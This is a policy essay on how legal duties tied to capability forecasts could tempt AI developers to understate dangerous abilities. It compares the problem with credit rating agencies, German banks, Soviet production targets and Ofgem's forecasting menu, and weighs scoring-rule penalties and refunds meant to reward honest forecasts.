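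Developers can benefit from how they label a model, just as they can from a low forecast. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, explaining that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Some outside researchers objected that the model's improvements made a report more important. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since it already had stronger models. But "frontier" had no fixed meaning in that dispute, and OpenAI, which would have had to write the report, decided whether the label applied.

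Other incentives push forecasts up. A company raising money wants investors to expect a great deal from its next model. But most investor hype is about abilities that customers pay for, so it is easier to reconcile with a low forecast of dangerous abilities than the weapons warning in Anthropic's prospectus is. A developer can tell shareholders that its next model will be excellent at programming and tell the government that it won't help anyone make chemical weapons, without contradicting itself. This would be harder with hacking, which improved along with coding in Mythos Preview.

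Some developers have taken precautions before they were sure they needed them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold in its policy. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, which errs toward overstating the model's capabilities. These choices suggest that not every developer will always pick the lowest figure.

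These two decisions are weaker evidence of how the same companies would act under a law. Both concerned finished models, which staff could test, and each company could decide what the higher rating would require. A reputation for caution attracts some customers and employees, and warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. If a high forecast meant an expensive legal duty during training, those benefits might no longer outweigh the expense.

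Some developers would probably forecast low if the penalties were as small as SB 1047's, particularly those short of money or close to the trigger. The bank evidence doesn't support the claim that all of them would.

### Telling shading from optimism and neglect

A run of low forecasts would not prove that developers were lying, because people misjudge their own projects even when they have no reason to deceive anyone. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members privately estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team finished eight years later.

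An AI developer's optimism can push a forecast too high or too low. An engineer who is proud of a new algorithm will overestimate the model's abilities, including the dangerous ones. A manager who believes the company builds safe products may underestimate the danger.

Old assumptions can also produce errors in one direction. After the oil crises of the 1970s, Danish forecasters assumed that weak traffic growth would last. They kept that assumption even after traffic recovered in the 1980s, and their average error grew from 3% to 55% over about a decade. AI forecasters who extend an old trend while progress is speeding up would make the same kind of mistake. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might go from showing few of the warning signs to showing all of them after a small increase in scale, so even a forecaster who watches for them could guess low.

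Sometimes nobody checks a forecast's assumptions. The traffic model for Airport Link, another Brisbane toll tunnel, assumed that drivers would prefer a toll road because it collected tolls electronically. Global Construction Review reports that the former lead forecaster agreed in court that this was "totally and utterly absurd". An error like that could go uncorrected because it was convenient, even if nobody planned it.

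The German bank study suggests that these causes are hard to separate. Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system, though they should have dropped if managers had simply ordered lower numbers. The underestimates were worst for loans made in the year after the reform. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform changed the banks' incentives, and that the models then became worse at measuring risk. A bank that stops looking for bad news can produce a low estimate that its staff sincerely believe.

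An AI developer could do the same by cancelling the small-scale experiments most likely to give an alarming result. Perjury law would not cover this, but a legal duty to run specified experiments would prohibit it. If most low forecasts come from neglect, a legislature should focus more on the forecasting procedure than on the penalty for lying.

### What would settle the question for AI

A legislature could test whether developers forecast low by copying the accident that made the German study possible. It could require developers to forecast both hacking ability and help with biological weapons, but attach duties to the hacking forecasts a year or two before the biological ones. Outside forecasters would answer the same questions. If developers' hacking forecasts fell relative to the outsiders' when the hacking duties began, and their biological forecasts did not, the most likely cause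 would be shading or convenient neglect. Comparing the two subjects would help rule out a general change in how fast AI was improving.

Forecasts that cluster just below the trigger would be another warning, visible before anyone has tested a model. Suppose honest forecasts were as likely to fall in the five percentage points below 20% as in the five points starting at 20%. If developers filed ten independent forecasts in that range, nine or more would fall below 20% by chance only about 1% of the time.

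Even that pattern could have an innocent explanation. A developer might shrink its training run until the real chance of crossing was below 20%, in which case the law would be working as intended. Comparing the forecasts with the planned runs would help to show whether developers had shrunk their runs or understated the chance.

Neither method can identify a particular liar from a few runs. To do that, investigators would need the estimates a company uses for its own decisions, such as how much security to buy or when to schedule tests for dangerous abilities. German banks revealed something about their real beliefs through the interest rates they charged. An AI developer that declares a 10% chance of dangerous hacking ability, but books a large team of hacking specialists to test for it, would similarly reveal something about its real estimate.

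## What credit rating agencies show about forecasters with a conflict of interest

Unlike the German banks, which gave their estimates to supervisors, credit rating agencies sell theirs to the public. After many of those forecasts failed in 2008, Congress made the agencies publish their track records and made them easier to sue. Reformers now propose both remedies for AI.

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay. The three largest agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, grade bonds on a scale that starts at AAA. Grades down to BBB− count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. The company that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays it. A high rating lets the issuer borrow more cheaply. It also has legal effects, because regulators have long written ratings into their rules. For example, a financial firm may have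 to hold less capital against a highly rated bond.

An AI developer that declares 19% instead of 40% gains in much the same way. But a rating agency judges someone else's debt and makes its money by selling ratings, so it loses business if nobody trusts them. A developer judges its own product, and its customers, who are buying the model, probably don't care about the forecast. Agencies therefore have more reason to be accurate than developers do, so any bias in their ratings is more worrying for AI.

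### What changed when issuers began to pay

Investors used to pay for ratings. Photocopiers made it easy to share an agency's reports without buying them, which was one reason the agencies began charging issuers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

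While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy would have raised Moody's ratings as well, so it can't explain the change. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The bias was modest, but S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees.

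Having investors pay for ratings again might not remove the bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who face capital requirements want bonds that pay well and still carry a good rating, so they also benefit from generous ratings. Fazeli blames the regulations that depend on ratings, regardless of who pays for the ratings. Similarly, moving a capability forecast to an outside firm would do little good if the developer still chose the firm and saved $30 million when the forecast was below 20%.

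The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that having issuers pay for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal. It points out that even among mortgage securities in the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The agencies therefore ranked the securities roughly correctly, which helps an investor choose between two bonds. But a legal trigger depends on how high the forecast probability is, and a developer that halved all its probabilities would still rank its models correctly.

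### Adjustments to the ratings of mortgage securities

The conflict grew during the housing boom. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the top three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. These included residential mortgage-backed securities, which pass on the payments from thousands of home loans, and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or securities and sell claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one can be rated AAA even if the pool is risky. The bank that arranges a CDO wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, and how large it can safely be depends on a forecast of how many of the assets will default together.

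Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings one leading agency gave to 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with the output of the agency's own model. The agency frequently allowed a larger AAA tranche than the model supported. In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang reported that 84% of the adjustments were upward, and that on average they added 12.1% of the CDO to the AAA tranche. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest modelled AAA tranches. In the bottom fifth, the modelled tranche was 42.6% of the CDO, and the agency added another 26.8%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

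The CDOs that received larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The managers' experience and features such as insurance might have justified departing from the agency's model, but they did not explain the adjustments. The agency also relaxed its standard for AAA. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA, one grade lower. With the adjustments and the looser standard combined, the average AAA tranche had about as much protection against losses as a BBB rating requires.

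None of this proves that anyone lied. According to the draft, the direct evidence of misconduct then available was mainly a few embarrassing emails. AI developers could produce the same pattern just as easily. A developer could run an approved forecasting method, get 40%, and then use "judgement" to lower the figure to 19%. If developers had to file the unadjusted figure alongside the final one, a regulator could check whether such adjustments nearly always lower the forecast.

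A second study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), comes closer to separating the effects of incentives from those of ignorance because it compares two departments of the same agency. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored CDOs after their sale and had different financial incentives. The CDOs for which the ratings division had been more favourable were more likely to be downgraded. An AI regulator could ask for separate forecasts from a developer's product team and its security team, although both would still work for a company that saves money when the capability forecast is low.

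### How badly the ratings failed

Losses on AAA-rated mortgage securities were smaller than readers would expect from most accounts of the crisis, which treat the ratings as a disaster. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that these securities had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes a passage that puts the loss at only 0.42% for AAA securities backed by subprime loans, which went to riskier borrowers. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies misrated AAA securities only modestly and question whether bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis.

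These figures don't contradict the findings about CDOs, because they cover the original mortgage securities. CDOs often bought the riskier slices of those securities, so their own AAA tranches could fail even when the AAA tranches of the originals held up. The two studies also measure failure differently, one by downgrades and the other by losses. A downgrade is an agency changing its forecast, possibly in a panic, whereas a loss is money that investors didn't get back. Losses are the better test because they are actual outcomes, and an AI registry should likewise score forecasts against test results, not against the developer's next forecast. Still, a 2.3% average loss is high for a grade meant to indicate almost no risk.

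### The settlements

The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, and in 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P had promised investors that business relationships would not affect its ratings. It admitted that executives had decided when to test and introduce updates to its CDO model partly based on how they would affect its business with issuers. It also admitted that it kept issuing and confirming positive ratings even though relevant staff knew in 2007 that many of the underlying home loans were delinquent and losses were probable.

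Moody's settled in January 2017 for nearly $864 million. According to the Justice Department, Moody's acknowledged that from 2004 it had used a more lenient standard for some AAA-rated CDOs than its published one, without telling the general market. One of its senior managers wrote "our ratings are 4 notches off" in October 2007, after a colleague's first check of the mortgage ratings.

The admissions concern how the agencies made their ratings. Neither company had to admit that a forecast was unlawful because it turned out wrong. The government could compare what the agencies had promised with what they did, which is easier than proving what an analyst believed about a particular bond. California's SB 53 allows a similar comparison for AI, since it penalises a large developer that ignores its own published framework.

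S&P paid about eight years after the last of the ratings in question, and Moody's about nine. Stuart Delery, then the acting associate attorney general, said that S&P would pay substantially more than it had earned from rating the securities in the lawsuit, but he didn't say how many times more. A penalty of that size deters a company only if the company is likely to get caught.

Moody's also agreed to keep its commercial staff out of rating decisions, to have a separate group review changes in its methods, and to stop tying certain employees' pay to the company's financial results. Its chief executive had to certify compliance for at least five years. A developer could adopt the first of these rules at little cost by not letting the manager whose budget would cover the $30 million take part in the forecast.

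### What Congress changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 combined disclosure, supervision and liability. Rating agencies already had to register with the SEC if they wanted official recognition. As amended, the U.S. Code's *§ 78o–7* requires each registered agency to publish, and update every year, statistics on how its ratings have performed over short, medium and long periods. The agency's chief executive must also attest to a yearly report on its internal controls.

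The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) set out rules for how agencies must present these statistics and disclose their rating histories. Without a common format, an agency could choose the periods and definitions that make it look good. The new form for the statistics took effect in January 2015, and the disclosure rule for rating histories took effect that June, almost five years after Congress acted.

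The SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for one class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to produce ratings "with integrity". It must consider whether the agency's ratings for that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period, so one bad rating is not enough. But the statute forbids the SEC and the states to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so officials can judge an agency's record but cannot tell it how to forecast. Under an AI safe harbor with a list of approved methods, officials would instead judge developers by their methods and not their record.

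Congress took away rating agencies' protection for forward-looking statements under the 1995 securities law and made it easier for investors to get a fraud lawsuit against an agency past its opening stage. Agencies had often defended their ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, which meant that investors had to show an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Under the new standard, it is enough that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of the security, according to Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*.

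This standard would suit capability forecasts fairly well, because it could apply to a developer that sincerely believed a low forecast only because it had avoided experiments that might have produced alarming results. It would not punish ordinary carelessness, since the failure has to be at least reckless.

### The failed attempt at expert liability

The third change failed almost immediately. When a company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC, and experts who consent to having their work quoted there are liable for material errors in that work. An SEC rule had exempted credit ratings until Dodd-Frank repealed it. After the repeal, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, an issuer of asset-backed securities needed a rating agency's consent to include its rating, and an agency that consented would take on an expert's liability.

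The agencies refused to consent to the use of their ratings in filings. Issuers of asset-backed securities couldn't complete their filings without ratings, and the market froze. The SEC then told these issuers that they could leave the ratings out. It made no such concession for corporate bonds, but the agencies kept withholding consent, so the new liability had little practical effect there either.

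When AECOM stopped forecasting toll-road traffic, the public lost one forecaster. The credit rating agencies had far more leverage, because a whole market depended on a few of them and they all refused at once. A handful of frontier developers would have similar leverage if a law banned any large training run without a certified forecast. If they all declined to certify, the government would have to halt the industry or retreat as the SEC did. SB 1047 avoided this problem by making certification optional.

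### What happened to ratings afterwards

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no evidence that more liability led to the more careful ratings that supporters of the reform expected. They studied 26,625 announcements of corporate bond ratings between January 2006 and May 2012, and concluded that after the reform agencies became more pessimistic and their ratings became less informative.

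After allowing for differences between firms, the odds that a bond received a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after Dodd-Frank as before. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors reacted less to downgrades, as they would if they thought agencies were downgrading bonds to protect themselves. Their reaction to upgrades stayed about the same.

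The unadjusted figures are less clear:

| Measure | Before Dodd-Frank | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ | BBB− |
| False warnings, as a share of all ratings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

Average ratings improved and false warnings became less common because companies were recovering from the recession. The first two findings therefore depend on how well the study adjusts for that recovery. Prices may also have reacted more strongly to downgrades before 2010 because investors were frightened.

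Dimitrov and colleagues have a good reply. Moody's and S&P have the most to lose from a damaged reputation in industries where Fitch, their main rival, has a small market share. The odds of a junk rating more than doubled in the quarter of the sample where Fitch's share was smallest, but did not change significantly elsewhere. A recession would not obviously produce that difference.

The study counts a junk rating as a "false warning" if the bond does not default within a year. That term is harsh, because a junk rating means only that default is more likely, and most junk bonds survive any given year. Similarly, a forecast that a model has a 10% chance of reaching a capability threshold is not wrong just because the model stays below it. The result did hold when the study allowed two years for a default and counted only lower grades of junk, which helps somewhat. A bigger gap is that no investment-grade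 bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the study could measure the harm from extra caution but not whether it prevented missed defaults. The study also excluded the mortgage products that had prompted the reform.

*Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings, apparently because they feared another downgrade. If so, the agencies' caution harmed the firms they rated.

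*The Game Changer* (2021) reports as a benefit that companies whose bonds were near the line between investment grade and junk became less likely to seek a third rating, which some had used to qualify as investment grade. But Dodd-Frank had also told regulators to stop relying on ratings, and a third rating is less useful when fewer rules depend on ratings. This gives some support to the sceptics who would keep legal duties off forecasts altogether. However, Bradshaw argues in a 2020 law review article that regulators still relied substantially on ratings and that the SEC's new Office of Credit Ratings had been ineffective.

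The effect of publishing the agencies' records is much less certain. The data used by Dimitrov and colleagues end more than two years before the SEC's new form took effect, so their results provide almost no evidence about public scoring. There is also little evidence that investors use the statistics. Some may have no reason to, since an investor who buys a bond because its rating satisfies a capital rule gains nothing from learning that the rating is generous.

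### Scores and liability for AI forecasts

Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities, so their accuracy should be much easier to measure than that of AI developers, who have few training runs. The SEC can act against a rating agency whose ratings are inaccurate over a sustained period, but a similar power would be nearly useless against a developer with so short a record.

Even 10,000 ratings provided less evidence than 10,000 independent forecasts would have, because nearly all of the securities depended on American house prices. A forecaster who was wrong about house prices would be wrong about thousands of securities at once. In 2006, a public record of the agencies' accuracy would probably have shown them doing well. AI forecasts could also share a hidden assumption, and a record built on earlier models would not expose it.

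Liability might also affect developers differently from rating agencies. When an agency rates an issuer unfairly low, the issuer pays the higher interest, so caution costs the agency little, whereas a developer pays for its own caution. Suppose a law fined every miss, honest or not, and a developer believed the chance of crossing the threshold was 15%. If declaring 20% would cost it $30 million in safeguards, it would do so only if the fine exceeded $200 million, since 15% of $200 million is $30 million. Under SB 1047's $50 million cap, a developer would still have more reason to forecast too low than too high.

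That changes once the developer has decided to buy the safeguards. If it believes the chance is 40% and has already accepted the $30 million cost, it loses nothing by declaring 90%, and the higher figure looks better if something goes wrong. If every developer above the trigger did this, the regulator could no longer tell which of them believed the chance was 40% and which believed it was 90%. Investors similarly learned less from a downgrade once agencies had a reason to issue it to protect themselves.

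## Can rules make honest forecasting pay?

A fine for every miss pushes some developers to forecast too low and others too high. In theory, a legislature can avoid both errors by choosing a penalty formula under which declaring the honest figure always costs the developer least. Such formulas exist and work well when the forecast has no other consequences, but they work badly when a difference of one percentage point determines whether the developer owes $30 million.

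### A penalty that favours the honest figure

Under a quadratic penalty, a developer pays *k*(*r* − *x*)². Here *r* is the probability it declares, *x* is 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* is a sum of money that the legislature chooses. This is the Brier score turned into a fine, and *k* is the largest possible fine, for declaring 0% when the model crosses. A developer that believes the chance is *p* expects to pay:

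*k*[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *kp*(1 − *p*) + *k*(*r* − *p*)²

As with the Brier score, only the second term depends on what the developer declares. This term is the average amount that lying adds to the penalty. It grows with the square of the gap between the declared probability and the one the developer believes, so small lies cost very little. If *k* is $100 million, shading the forecast by 15 percentage points costs $2.25 million on average, and shading it by one point costs $10,000.

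If duties depend on the forecast and cost *c* times the declared probability *r*, a developer whose actual belief is *p* minimises *cr* + *k*(*r* − *p*)² by declaring *r* = *p* − *c*/(2*k*). With *c* at $30 million and *k* at $100 million, it understates its belief by 15 points, declaring 25% when it believes 40%. That saves $4.5 million in duties and adds $2.25 million to the expected fine.

Every developer with a belief above 15% understates it by the same 15 points, so a regulator that knows *c* could add them back. It could not recover lower beliefs, which are all declared as 0%, and *c* is hard to know. Suppose a developer believes 40%, but the safeguards also slow its research and really cost it $50 million. It will understate its belief by 25 points and declare 15%. The regulator will add back only 15 points and conclude that the developer believes 30%.

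### Why sharp thresholds are so hard to defend

Under the law in the example run, the whole $30 million falls due once the declared probability reaches 20%. A developer that believes the probability is 40% can avoid it by declaring just under 20%, which adds *k* × 0.2², or 0.04*k*, to its expected fine. Honesty pays only if 0.04*k* is at least $30 million, so *k* must be at least $750 million, which is more than the run costs.

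A fine on that scale also hurts honest developers. A developer that correctly declares a 40% chance of its model crossing the threshold owes $270 million if the model crosses it and $120 million if it doesn't, an average of $180 million. The legislature could offset this by paying every developer a fixed sum, which wouldn't change the incentive to be honest, but few legislatures would want to justify that payment.

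Even $750 million doesn't make everyone honest. A developer whose belief is *d* above the trigger shades if *kd*² is less than $30 million, so there is always a range of beliefs just above 20% that leads to shading:

| Largest fine (*k*) | Beliefs at which shading pays |
|---|---|
| $750 million | 20% to 40% |
| $3 billion | 20% to 30% |
| $12 billion | 20% to 25% |
| $300 billion | 20% to 21% |

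How much this matters depends on whether 20% is the right trigger. If the safeguards prevent an average loss of $150 million when a model is dangerous, skipping them when the developer believes the chance of danger is 21% costs society a net of only $1.5 million (0.21 × $150 million − $30 million). If they prevent an average loss of $1 billion, the net cost is $180 million.

A legislature could also allow for the shading when it sets the trigger. With *k* at $3 billion and a trigger of 10%, a developer whose true estimate is 20% or more finds it cheaper to report honestly and buy the safeguards. Developers with estimates between 10% and 20% all declare just under 10% and avoid the requirement. The developers that should have safeguards end up with them, but the regulator learns little from a declaration of 9.9%.

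The same conflict arises when AI agents must report their confidence before they may act alone. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses a scoring rule combined with an approval threshold and works out when honest reporting fails. In that model, the agents make the reports, not the companies that train them.

### Cancelling the developer's stake

A legislature could remove the $30 million instead of outweighing it with a huge fine. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall and so gains from predicting rain. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty the forecaster's best choice only if it equals the payment from an ordinary proper scoring rule minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision.

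For the example run, the state could refund the $30 million to any developer that declares 20% or more, and add a small quadratic fine. No developer would then save money by declaring 19%. Taxpayers would pay for security at some of the richest companies in the world, although $300 million for ten runs is small compared with the $1 billion that the safeguards might save on a single dangerous model. The state could instead charge $30 million to every developer that declares less than 20%. That would cost taxpayers nothing, but developers of harmless models would pay as much as everyone else.

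A third version fines a developer a flat $150 million if it declares a probability below 20% and the model then crosses the capability threshold. If the developer believes the probability is 21%, the expected fine for declaring less than 20% is $31.5 million, so the safeguards are cheaper. At 19% the expected fine is $28.5 million, and it makes sense to skip them. Because the fine and the duty to add safeguards both change at 20%, this rule gives developers the right incentive even when their beliefs are very close to 20%, which no quadratic fine can do. But it also fines honest developers who are unlucky, and one that believes the probability is 10% would pay an average of $15 million for its exemption. The state would also have to detect and fine every crossing that follows a low forecast. If it punished only half of them, the fine would have to double to $300 million.

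All three versions require the regulator to know what the duty costs the developer. Boutilier shows that if the regulator's estimates are accurate to within some margin, a forecaster can gain at most twice that margin by misreporting, so even a partial refund is useful. If the state refunds $30 million and the true cost is $35 million, only $5 million of the stake remains, and the fine needed to keep the example developer honest drops from $750 million to $125 million. However, developers would have a reason to overstate their security costs.

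Boutilier recommends asking forecasters whose interests match the decision-maker's, who have little stake in the decision, or who can't refuse to forecast. A frontier developer could meet only the last condition. Where certification is optional, as it was under SB 1047, a developer facing an expected fine of $180 million for honestly forecasting 40% would buy the safeguards and declare no forecast.

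### Duties that rise gradually

Gradual duties make a moderate fine more useful. If the example developer's duties cost $30 million times the declared probability, it declares 35% when *k* is $300 million and 38% when *k* is $750 million. With the sharp threshold, a *k* of $750 million is barely enough to stop it declaring 19.9%.

This works for precautions that a developer can buy in small amounts, such as hours of expert testing or more frequent tests of snapshots. It doesn't work for safeguards such as a secure data centre, because half of one protects nothing. For those, the law could use a lottery with published odds. A developer that declares a probability below 10% would never have to build the safeguard, and one that declares a probability above 30% always would. Between those thresholds, the chance of having to build it would rise linearly with the declared probability. The developer's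 expected cost would then rise gradually, even though it builds either the whole safeguard or none of it.

The lottery halves the fine needed to keep the example developer honest, from $750 million to $375 million. At that level, its best lie is to declare 20%, which gives it a 50% chance of avoiding the safeguards. The lie's expected cost is $15 million for safeguards plus $15 million in extra fines, the same as forecasting honestly and buying the safeguards. Boutilier makes the related point that keeping the trigger secret reduces the temptation to misreport but can't remove it. Under either approach, two developers with identical forecasts could face different duties, which a court might find arbitrary.

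### Asking for a level

A legislature could ask for a test score instead of a probability. The developer would declare the score that it is 90% sure its model will not exceed. Jose and Winkler developed proper scoring rules for such forecasts in 2009, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020).

The standard rule is pinball loss, which penalizes errors in the two directions at different rates. For a 90% level, the penalty per point is nine times as high when the model beats the declared score as when it falls short, for example $9 million against $1 million. Raising the declared score by one point then saves $9 million if the model exceeds it and costs $1 million if it doesn't. The expected saving and expected cost are equal when the model has a one in ten chance of exceeding the declared score, which is the level the law requires.

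A developer might think its next model is equally likely to score anything from 50 to 80 on a hacking test. If asked for the score that the model has a 90% chance of not exceeding, the developer's honest answer would be 77. But if duties cost $1 million for each declared point above 50, the developer will declare 74, which the model has a 20% chance of exceeding.

The law can correct this by fining the developer $10 million for each point of understatement and dropping the charge for overstating, since the duties already discourage high declarations. Raising the declaration by a point then adds $1 million in duties, but saves $10 million in fines if the model exceeds the new declaration. The expected saving equals the added cost when the chance of exceeding the declaration is 10%, so the developer declares 77. Its duties cost $27 million and its average fine is $1.5 million. Declaring 60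 would save $17 million in duties but raise the average fine to about $67 million.

This costs honest developers much less than the quadratic fine, and it measures how far off a forecast was. Regulators can also check forecasts by counting how often models exceed their declared levels, as bank regulators count exceptions for trading desks. But points on a test may not correspond to equal amounts of danger, and a test that strong models max out can't measure a large miss.

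Making honest forecasting pay also depends on duties that increase gradually with the declared score. If the whole $30 million falls due at a score of 70, the same developer will declare just under 70 unless the penalty under ordinary pinball loss is about $33 million for each point of understatement. At that rate, a model that scored 80 would cost the company $330 million.

### Soviet production targets

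Soviet planners tried something similar. Factory managers used to understate what they could produce because a low target was easier to beat. A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target and tied its bonus to the choice. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the economist Weitzman worked out the effects of this scheme.

The planners first set a tentative target *y*₀ and a bonus *B*₀ for meeting it. The enterprise then chooses a target *t*, and after producing *y* it receives:

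- *B*₀ + β(*t* − *y*₀) + α(*y* − *t*) if it meets or beats its target
- *B*₀ + β(*t* − *y*₀) − γ(*t* − *y*) if it falls short

An enterprise does best by forecasting honestly if 0 < α < β < γ. It must earn more for an extra unit it promised (β) than for one it didn't (α), and it must lose more for each promised unit it fails to deliver (γ) than it earned by promising it. Official standards set γ at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below β.

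At rates of 70, 100 and 130 roubles, a factory that has a tentative target of 100 tonnes and knows it can make 120 adds 2,000 roubles to its bonus by promising 120. Promising either 100 or 140 adds 1,400. Weitzman finds that when output is uncertain, the factory picks the target it has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of meeting, which is 50% at these rates. A manager who dislikes risk will pick a somewhat safer target.

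The $10 million fine in the hacking example reverses this scheme, with the developer promising a low score instead of high output. Each declared point costs β = $1 million in duties, each point of understatement costs γ = $10 million, and α is zero because nobody refunds the cost of unnecessary safeguards. The formula gives (10 − 1)/(10 − 0), or 90%. Refunding half that cost would raise α to $0.5 million, and a fine of $5.5 million a point would then give the same 90%.

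Weitzman left one problem open, known as the ratchet effect. Planners tend to base next year's target on this year's output, so an enterprise that does conspicuously well gets a harder target. A developer whose test results determine its next round of duties would likewise have a reason to hold those results down. The Soviet reform was meant to weaken the ratchet effect by fixing the rates for five years, which would be far too long for AI.

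Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see it work in practice. There were already reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it and that planners weren't sure how strictly to apply it. Grigoriadis states in university lecture slides that letting enterprises raise their own targets did not work in practice. That is thin evidence, and many other features of a planned economy could have undermined a bonus scheme.

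### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

Britain provides much better evidence. Ofgem, the energy regulator, limits how much gas and electricity networks may charge customers. A company may forecast high costs in the hope of a generous allowance, and it keeps part of whatever it doesn't spend. From 2013 Ofgem used a menu called the Information Quality Incentive to make accurate forecasts pay better.

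A company's forecast determined its allowance, its share of any underspending or overspending, and a fixed bonus or charge. If Ofgem's own estimate was £100 million, a forecast of £100 million gave an allowance of £100 million, a 50% share and a £2.5 million bonus. A forecast of £120 million gave an allowance of £105 million, a 45% share and a £0.25 million charge. A company that then spent £100 million would gain £2.5 million if it had forecast £100 million, but £2 million if it had forecast £120 million.

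The menu for transmission networks, in Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018), gave these rewards in millions of pounds:

| Actual cost | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.13 |
| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | **−11.38** |

In every row, the company does best if its forecast matches its actual cost. The loss from a wrong forecast grows with the square of the error, as under the quadratic penalty, but it is small. Exaggerating by £10 million loses the company about £125,000.

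The companies exaggerated anyway. By 2018 their forecasts were about 18% above what they then expected to spend. Ofgem calculated that accurate forecasts would have earned gas distributors about £45 million more and electricity distributors about £100 million more. It acknowledged that some of the gap may reflect real savings the companies found later. But in a consultation document quoted by Utility Week, Ofgem found it "very hard to conclude that the IQI was effective" at revealing companies' best estimates.

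The most likely reason is that companies' forecasts also influenced Ofgem's own cost estimate. The calculation assumes that this estimate stays at £100 million whatever the company forecasts. If a higher forecast raises the estimate by £1 million, the company gains about £500,000, so an exaggeration that costs £125,000 pays for itself once it raises the estimate by about £250,000. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) dropped the menu and gave Ofgem's lack of a view of costs independent of the companies' as the most important reason. It also called the menu complex and often misunderstood.

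Some companies defended the idea and said it would have worked better if Ofgem had published the details before they submitted their plans. Ofgem had considered a stronger version in *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018). Under the old gas menu, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million by being wrong. The stronger menu would have raised that loss to £2 million. But a larger penalty doesn't help much if the company can still influence the regulator's estimate.

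Ofgem's replacement relies less on companies' own figures. Companies keep 50% of savings on costs that Ofgem can estimate independently and 15% on the rest, and they pay a 10% penalty on poorly justified costs that Ofgem removes. Electricity distributors also moved to a range of 15% to 50%, according to Oxera (2021). Those whose earlier plans had not won fast-track approval had kept 53% to 58%. The latest price controls keep the accompanying reward for good business plans (Oxera, 2025).

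An early draft of the replacement also had a sharp threshold. It would have fined any company whose forecast was more than 4% above Ofgem's. Ofgem removed the cut-off after seven respondents complained of "cliff edges", since two nearly identical forecasts could be treated very differently. One pointed out that a company already above 4% would pay nothing extra for inflating its plan further.

An AI law could use a menu that compares a developer's declared level with an official forecast. The British experience is a warning against basing that forecast mainly on what developers file, because every developer would then gain by filing low. AI regulators would also have less to check filings against than Ofgem, which had years of past spending on pipes and cables.

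### Licences that unsafe providers won't want

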